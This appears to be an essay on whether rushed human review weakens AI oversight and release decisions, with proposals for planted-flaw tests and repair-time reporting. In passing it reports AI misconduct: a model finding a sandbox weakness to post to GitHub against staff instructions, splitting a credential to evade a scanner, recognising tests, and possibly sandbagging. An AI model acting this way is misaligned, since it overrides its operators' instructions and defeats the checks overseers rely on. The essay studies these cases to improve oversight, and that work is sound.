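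The figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often people would have chosen the same option without the agent, which Pistillo and colleagues don't report. If people would have chosen it 80% of the time anyway, the agent's influence was small, and if 50%, it was very large. Leaning towards accepting advice is also sensible when the adviser is more accurate than the person. The danger is that people may be just as ready to accept advice when somebody has set the adviser up to mislead them, as in this trial.

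Anthropic has described the same risk among its own staff, warning in a passage that Pistillo and colleagues quote that teams "may accept code changes they don't fully understand". Time pressure probably makes this worse, because forming an independent opinion takes much longer than agreeing. A reviewer with 40 AI proposals and one afternoon has time to agree with them all but not to work out her own answer to each.

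If an AI summary leaves out the worrying part of a transcript, a human reader who relies on it is unlikely to notice, however sceptical she is. She can read the full transcript, but then the summary saves her no time.

### Planted flaws and a clock for repairs

Pistillo and colleagues propose directly measuring how well human reviewers catch flaws. Testers would plant flaws throughout the agents' work, such as a code change with a hidden way in for attackers, and count how many both the monitors and the human reviewers missed. For major decisions, such as whether to release a model, they would plant flawed AI proposals and count how many the responsible person overrode. Airports and clinical laboratories already run tests of this kind.

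So far, companies have only let outsiders test the automated part of review. Apollo has planted failures in real transcripts to see what monitors at Anthropic and OpenAI would miss. Pistillo and colleagues say that nobody has run, or at least published, a comparable test of the human reviewers behind those monitors. Apollo has some interest in the proposal, since it runs such tests, but the companies' own statements support this claim. Anthropic has said that it "did not run extensive evaluations" of its summary and human review steps, and OpenAI lists reliability standards for human reviewers as future work.

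Where testers plant the flaws greatly affects the miss rate they measure. Suppose they put 100 flaws into the agents' work. The monitor flags 80, the filter passes 40 of those to human reviewers, and the reviewers catch 30. The company misses 70% of the flaws, but its reviewers miss only 25% of the ones they see. Publishing only the 70% figure would make good reviewers look bad, while the 25% figure alone would hide the 60 flaws that never reached them.

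The small number of manual readings also limits the test. With 40 planted cases, the reviewers' miss rate of 25% has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points. Planting all 40 in one week would nearly double a weekly load of 50 readings, and reviewers would soon guess that cases were being planted. Planting two a week would be less conspicuous but would take 20 weeks, and by then the company might have a new model, monitor and staff.

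The other proposal is to publish how long it takes to deal with a problem, split into the time from the agent's action to the flag, from the flag to human review, and from review to repair. Companies have published some of these figures. Anthropic says people almost always review a transcript within a week of its creation, and within a few days early in a model's deployment. In OpenAI's network escape of 20 September, the monitor flagged the problem within 15 minutes, a person began reviewing it three minutes later, and OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours after that. Hiring more reviewers would have saved at most three minutes, because nearly all the delay after the flag came once review had begun.

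Neither company publishes such times for all its flags, so an outsider can't tell whether the times increase when volume rises. Pistillo and colleagues want governments to treat a sudden increase as a warning that the human reviewers are overwhelmed. They suggest that a US government body, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, set a common standard for reporting these measures.

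A reviewer could shorten these times by dismissing flags quickly, and the times would exclude any problem that nobody has found yet. Anthropic's contractor channel had no biological filters for 11 months. Anthropic could still have reported excellent times for its biological filters during that period, because a channel that records no flags doesn't affect the average.

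## Does the evidence carry over to AI release decisions?

Very little of the evidence on hurried review comes from people who were judging an AI model. Applying it to AI releases takes an argument with four premises:

1. In file review, people with less time or more cases miss a larger share of defects.
2. The review before an AI release is file review in the respects that matter.
3. Limits on time or workload really do constrain the people who carry it out.
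4. When their time runs out, the release goes ahead by default.

Together these imply that rushed AI reviews let through more dangerous releases than unhurried ones would.

Consider a company that reviews 12 possible releases a year, 2% of them dangerous. If less reading time raises the miss rate from 30% to 55%, as halving the time did in the random-search example, the company lets through about one extra dangerous model every 17 years. It could not detect that increase in misses from its own record, no matter how much damage the one model did.

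### What AI researchers have borrowed from other industries

Older industries already serve as models for AI oversight. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) proposes safety cases for AI partly because aviation and nuclear power already use them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) draws lessons from food testing, aviation and financial audit, among other fields, but warns that these fields are not gold standards in every respect and do not solve the problems peculiar to AI. *The Watchtower Imperative* (Williams and Scurrell, 2026) is less cautious, moving almost directly from outside oversight of aircraft, medicines and company accounts to the claim that AI needs it too.

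In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, safety assurance specialists Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) criticise the usual argument for AI safety cases. The argument is that dangerous industries use safety cases and their techniques can help with AI, so AI developers should use safety cases too. This works only if developers adopt those techniques. Engineers in the established industries build a safety case from the first design until the product's retirement, whereas AI developers mostly write one after training, to justify a release. Feakins and colleagues worry that the result could be "paper safety", a document used to approve a decision without real scrutiny.

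The condition that Buhl, Brundage and their colleagues set also applies to the four-premise argument about time. They want to copy institutions, which can lose their value if companies adopt only the outward form. The four-premise argument relies instead on a pattern in how people read under pressure. That pattern should carry over wherever the readers and their task are similar enough, whatever the company calls its documents.

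### Less time, more misses

The best evidence for the first premise still comes from the patent office, where the same examiner grants more patents after each cut in hours, and the extra patents seem to be weaker. The main objection is that examiners may grant more partly because they are more willing to approve. More time also doesn't help once a reviewer has found everything she can, so the premise holds only over some range of hours.

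Whether AI reviewers are in that range depends on how long the defects take to find, and that time changes quickly. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests AI models, compared two models released six months apart. For some kinds of harmful request, defeating one model's protections took experts 40 times as much effort as defeating the other's. Every system the Institute tested remained vulnerable, according to its official summary, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*.

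Suppose breaking the older model takes ten minutes on average and breaking the newer one takes 400. In the random-search model, a tester with one hour breaks the older model almost every time and the newer one only 14% of the time. With eight hours, she breaks the newer one 70% of the time. The newer model is better protected, but a company that allowed only an hour of testing would usually pass a model that a patient attacker could break in a day. In one real case, the Institute's testers took about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

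Those figures concern testing, where people interact with the model, and nobody seems to have measured the same effect in people who read the resulting reports. The claim that less time makes review worse is well supported, but the size of the effect for AI is unknown. More cases also make review worse when they leave less time for each one, but there is little evidence that volume has a separate effect.

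### Is a release review a file review?

OpenAI's senior reviewers work from a file, and even outside experts' judgements reach them as documents in it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a rule that lets the company's Safety Advisory Group (SAG) seek independent expert opinions, which then form "one part of the holistic evidence that SAG reviews".

A company makes a few large release decisions, while a patent office makes hundreds of thousands of small ones. A senior group with a single important file may read it with unusual care, and we can't predict what that group will do from an average over thousands of routine files. But each release decision depends on many smaller ones. The people who judge each test result, odd transcript and incident before writing the summary have many cases, like patent examiners. If they run short of time, the senior group gets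 a less complete file and may not know what is missing.

AI reviewers also lack a settled standard. Brundage and colleagues observe that the criteria for passing or failing a test of a dangerous ability are often implicit. A patent examiner who overlooks an earlier document has made a definite mistake, because the law defines what counts. But if nobody has defined an acceptable level of risk, two AI reviewers with unlimited time can disagree without either having missed anything. This makes miss rates harder to apply to AI review, but haste is still a concern because a vague standard is easier to relax just before a launch than a precise one.

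Feedback is slow as well. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) notes that the developer's fairness results for GPT-3.5 appeared a year and a half after its release. Williams and Scurrell point to harms such as emotional dependence on a chatbot, which build up over months of use and can't show up in a short test. Patent examiners also get little feedback, but each application resembles the last, and they recovered much of what they lost after each cut in hours. People who review AI models may find it harder to adapt, because each new model can fail in new ways.

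The most serious objection is that a model may behave differently when people test it. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) cites research on OpenAI's o3 in which signs in the model's stated reasoning that it recognised a test rose from 2% to over 20% during one phase of training. Recognising a test doesn't prove that the model changed its behaviour. But the paper also describes an Anthropic model, nicknamed "Hacker-Opus", that had learned to pursue rewards. Automated tests did not detect severe misalignment in it, although it showed a strong tendency to join in a simulated version of the Hugging Face attack.

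*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* reached a similar judgement about Gemini 2.5 Pro. The tests moderately supported the claim that the model performed poorly on the set tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked the same abilities in real use. Google DeepMind had not ruled out that the model was deliberately underperforming. The nearest precedent is Boeing, which kept awkward simulator results from the regulator, but in that case people withheld the results, and investigators could later find them in the company's records.

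Suppose, for example, that 60% of dangers leave no trace in the file, and that cutting the reading time raises the miss rate for the other 40% from 30% to 55%. The overall miss rate then rises from 72% to 82%. That 10-point increase is much smaller than the 25 points the file-review evidence alone would suggest, and even an unhurried reader misses most of the dangers.

The second premise is therefore only partly right. It holds for reading and weighing evidence, but older file reviews mostly covered things that could not react to being tested, the way an AI model might.

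### Do time limits really bind?

The evidence usually carries over to outside testers. Brundage and colleagues write that evaluators rarely get more than a few weeks and often get only days, and that lack of time and resources may be the biggest barrier to rigorous work. The EU's Code of Practice treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Yet *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that outside evaluators had one week with Claude Sonnet 4 and one with Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to the paper, people with three weeks or less usually can't design new tests or rerun failed ones, so they often find only obvious weaknesses.

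There is much less data about company staff, who can study a model throughout its training and may need a shorter period at the end. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological dangers, would help fill this gap by having companies state how long their safety teams had to consider the results before release. It describes a few hours or days as a sign of "a hurried approach to risk management".

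#### Good tests may be scarcer than hours

Some failures of review have little to do with how much time the reviewer has. In July 2026 OpenAI described a model built to work alone for long periods. Staff had told it to post the results of one task only to Slack, the company's internal messaging service, but the task's own instructions said to submit them to GitHub, a public code-sharing site. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the sealed environment meant to contain it, and then posted the results to GitHub. In another case it split an access credential in two so that a security scanner would not recognise it.

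OpenAI's existing tests had missed this behaviour. Earlier models had given up when they met such a barrier. A reviewer could have spent 200 hours studying those test results without learning that the new model would keep trying.

This is a strong objection to giving the final reader more time, but a weaker one to the premise as a whole, because designing a better test also takes time. A company might do better to give its testers eight weeks and its readers two days than the reverse. But more time won't help with dangers that nobody knows how to build a valid test for.

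#### What automation can cover

AI tools also let each reviewer cover far more material. After the Hugging Face incident, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, examined roughly 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message-board entries. At ten seconds per entry, one person would need about 3,300 hours to read the message board alone. According to Charnock and colleagues' paper on embedded assessments, the investigators worked on site for six days and spent about $400,000 on AI analysis.

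Automation made that review possible, but time was still short. OpenAI had planned for two days on site but agreed to more so that the investigators could clear up questions and fix limitations in earlier drafts. The investigators relied on AI agents that were often unreliable, and checking such agents' work also takes hours.

The third premise holds up well for outside evaluators and is probably true of many company reviewers. It is weakest if it means that reading time is the main limit, because reviewers may find it harder to get a valid test than another week for review.

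### What happens when time runs out

Feakins and colleagues describe how approval can become the default even under strict written rules. In much of the work they criticise, a model counts as safe because its developer "cannot find issues with the system upon deployment". By contrast, engineers consider an aircraft engine safe largely because of decisions they made throughout its design, with testing as one step among many. If safety means that nobody found a problem, a shorter search makes safety easier to demonstrate, which puts the AI reviewer in the same position as the patent examiner.

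However, companies have delayed and shelved releases, including GPT-6.1 Astra. But most of those delays followed evidence of a problem, so they are weak evidence of what happens when a hurried review finds nothing. The exception is when a company assumes the worst because it is unsure, as OpenAI did with Astra's cyber abilities in August.

The fourth premise is thus largely true of dangers that nobody has noticed and largely false of dangers that reviewers have already flagged.

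#### Staged release and withdrawal

A company can also reduce the harm from a missed danger by releasing a model to a few people, watching it closely and withdrawing it if something goes wrong. *FLARE-AI* (2026) describes evaluation after release as an essential complement to testing beforehand. For example, OpenAI found the failures in its long-running model during limited internal use, paused access, built new tests from them, and restored access with stronger monitoring. In July it reported no serious evasion of its safeguards in the several weeks since.

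Releasing a model to fewer people at first can prevent a lot of harm if harm grows with use. If a company releases a flawed model to ten million people and notices the flaw after ten days, total exposure is 100 million user-days. If it starts with 100,000 people and takes 30 days to notice the flaw because fewer people encounter it, exposure is three million user-days.

However, withdrawing a model doesn't undo what has already happened. OpenAI quickly closed the model's public submission on GitHub, but other participants in that coding contest had already seen the method and used it in their own entries. This was harmless, but a stolen database or instructions for a weapon would spread in the same way. A company also can't recall a model once it has published the files for anyone to download. Slow harms may not appear until after the limited stage ends, and the same overloaded reviewers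 may be responsible for spotting trouble during that stage.

Staged release therefore weakens the argument considerably when harms are gradual and reversible, but hardly at all when they are sudden and permanent. The argument is strongest for an irreversible danger that a careful reader could have found in the file.

### A danger that appears in week six

Suppose a new model can carry out a long attack on a company's network, but only inside specially built software that lets it plan, keep notes and retry. The testers begin with their standard tests, take five weeks to build this software and get it working, and first see the ability in week six.

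| Length of review | What the file contains at the end | What a careful reader could notice | Likely outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| One week | Low scores on standard tests | No test covered long attacks | Release, unless the gap itself is a reason to refuse |
| Four weeks | Low scores and half-built software, perhaps with one odd partial success | An unfinished line of inquiry | Release on schedule, or an extension |
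| Open-ended | The ability itself, if testing is still under way in week six | The danger | Stronger protections or no release |

The four-week review meets the EU's standard of 20 business days but still misses the danger, because finding it takes weeks of preparation and the chance of discovery is zero until that preparation is complete. The three weeks added to a one-week review therefore help only if someone acts on the unfinished work. If testers instead found dangers at random, with an average search time of six weeks, they would find this one 15% of the time in one week and 49% of the time in four.

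In their paper on embedded assessments, Charnock and colleagues argue that a hard deadline may discourage evaluators from pursuing an important surprise if it would delay the planned work. An evaluator who sees one partial success in week four has to choose between investigating it and finishing her report. A rule that any unexplained result extends the review would remove that choice, but if extensions were unpopular, it would also give evaluators less reason to record small oddities.

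An open-ended review can also miss the danger if it stops too soon. If the rule is to stop after two weeks without a new finding, and the last finding came at the end of week three, the review ends after week five, one week too early. Charnock and colleagues suggest continuing until the evaluators meet criteria agreed beforehand, possibly with a maximum length. A criterion that required a working test of long attacks would have kept this review going, but harmless models would have to wait for the same test. The developer may also change the model during a long review, so that the version in week six differs slightly from the one that passed in week one.

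A reader who spent a month with the one-week file could not discover the ability, because the file contains no evidence of it, but she could notice that no test covered long attacks and refuse to sign. The evidence from patent examiners bears on whether a hurried reader would notice that gap, but not on how quickly testers could build the software.

If the company releases the model after one week, somebody outside may build similar software. The company might see the first attempt in time to stop it if only a few hundred vetted users have access and it monitors them closely. With millions of users, the first person to succeed may be an attacker, who has good reason to keep it secret.

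### Which findings transfer

The table sorts the main findings from other fields by where they should apply. "Bulk review" means reading large numbers of transcripts or code changes.

| Earlier finding | Applies to | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Examiners with fewer hours do less of the slow searching | Release review | Any reader short of time can drop checks that require joining several documents |
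| Approvals bunch just before deadlines | Release review | Launch dates give people the same reasons to finish |
| Auditors under pressure sign for steps they skipped | Release review | A skipped check looks the same as a completed one in any record |
| Two reviewers miss many of the same defects | Release review | Both read the same file, with the same gaps |
| Managers overrule reviewers or never hear their concerns | Release review | Company reviewers also answer to people who want to launch |
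| Searchers miss more targets when targets are rare | Bulk review only | The habit forms over many quick, similar cases |
| Inspectors find less as the day goes on | Bulk review only | The effect needs several cases a day |
| Programmers who read code faster find fewer defects | Bulk review only | The material is similar, but a release file is mostly argument and results |
| Caps on daily cases protect reviewers' attention | Bulk review only | A cap needs many cases of comparable size |
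| Grant rates rise by 9 to 19 percentage points | Neither | The size depends on patent law and on how examiners earn credit |
| Drugs approved near deadlines have more safety problems | Neither | Researchers dispute the size, and later drug warnings have no close equivalent in AI |
| Parole judges grant fewer requests late in a session | Neither | Hearings took six minutes, and refusal was the easier choice |
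| Twenty minutes per medical record is enough | Neither | The method estimates an average, while a release needs one correct answer |

The direction and mechanism of an effect are most of what carries over to AI release decisions. The numbers don't carry over because they depend on each field's rules, pay and material.

The result on rare targets may not carry over even to bulk review, because automated filters change how common serious cases are among the transcripts people read. Serious cases are not rare if they make up 18 of the 50 transcripts read in a week, but two would be only 4%, which is within the range where searchers in the laboratory missed many more targets. An update to the filters could therefore make the same reader less alert.

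### A study that could test the argument

A company could test most of the argument with old release files, which contain the reports, test results and transcripts from past models. Researchers would plant six serious flaws in each file, such as a test run with the wrong settings or a transcript of a sandbox escape labelled harmless. They would also include six items that look odd but that experts had already confirmed were sound. Counting how many of each kind reviewers flag would show whether hurried reviewers notice less or are more willing to approve.

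Twenty reviewers would each read two different files, one in 8 hours and one in 24, in random order. The researchers would also vary two other things at random:

- Half the files would contain only the original tests. The other half would add tests that the company developed after later incidents, and some of the planted flaws would be visible only in those.
- Half the forms would ask the reader to approve unless she had an objection. The other half would require her to confirm specific facts before approving.

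Each part of the design tests a different premise. If readers caught as many flaws in 8 hours as in 24, the first premise would be false for this kind of file. If the added tests helped much more than the added hours, valid tests would be the scarcer resource. If the stricter form prevented most of the bad approvals in the 8-hour group, a company could protect itself by changing the default without delaying the launch.

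The 40 readings would take 640 hours, or 16 working weeks for one person, and would include 120 planted flaws for each length of time. That is enough to detect a rise in the miss rate from 30% to 55%, even after allowing for correlation between flaws read by the same person, but too few to detect a rise to 40% or to show reliably how the three factors combine. Flaws would also be unusually common, at six per file, so the study could not measure the effect of rarity.

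A second experiment is needed to measure how long testers need, because file reading can't show this. The company would train a model to have several hidden but harmless behaviours that stand in for dangerous ones, and give it to teams who don't know what the behaviours are. If each team worked for eight weeks and logged the date of every discovery, the researchers could see what it had found by weeks one, four and eight. A few other teams should be told at the start that they have only one week, because people who expect eight weeks may begin slowly.

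An outside body should hold the list of planted flaws and have the right to publish the results, favourable or not. Embedded evaluators would suit this role because Charnock and colleagues recommend that they keep editorial control over their findings.

Both experiments use old files, which reviewers can refuse without losing anyone money, so they don't show what reviewers do when revenue is at stake. To test this, a company could randomly decide before each real release whether reviewers get their usual time or two extra weeks. No review would be shorter than it is now, and researchers would count the objections, additional tests and delays that followed. With 12 releases a year, each group would have only about six, so several companies would have to pool their results for years to detect anything but a very large effect.
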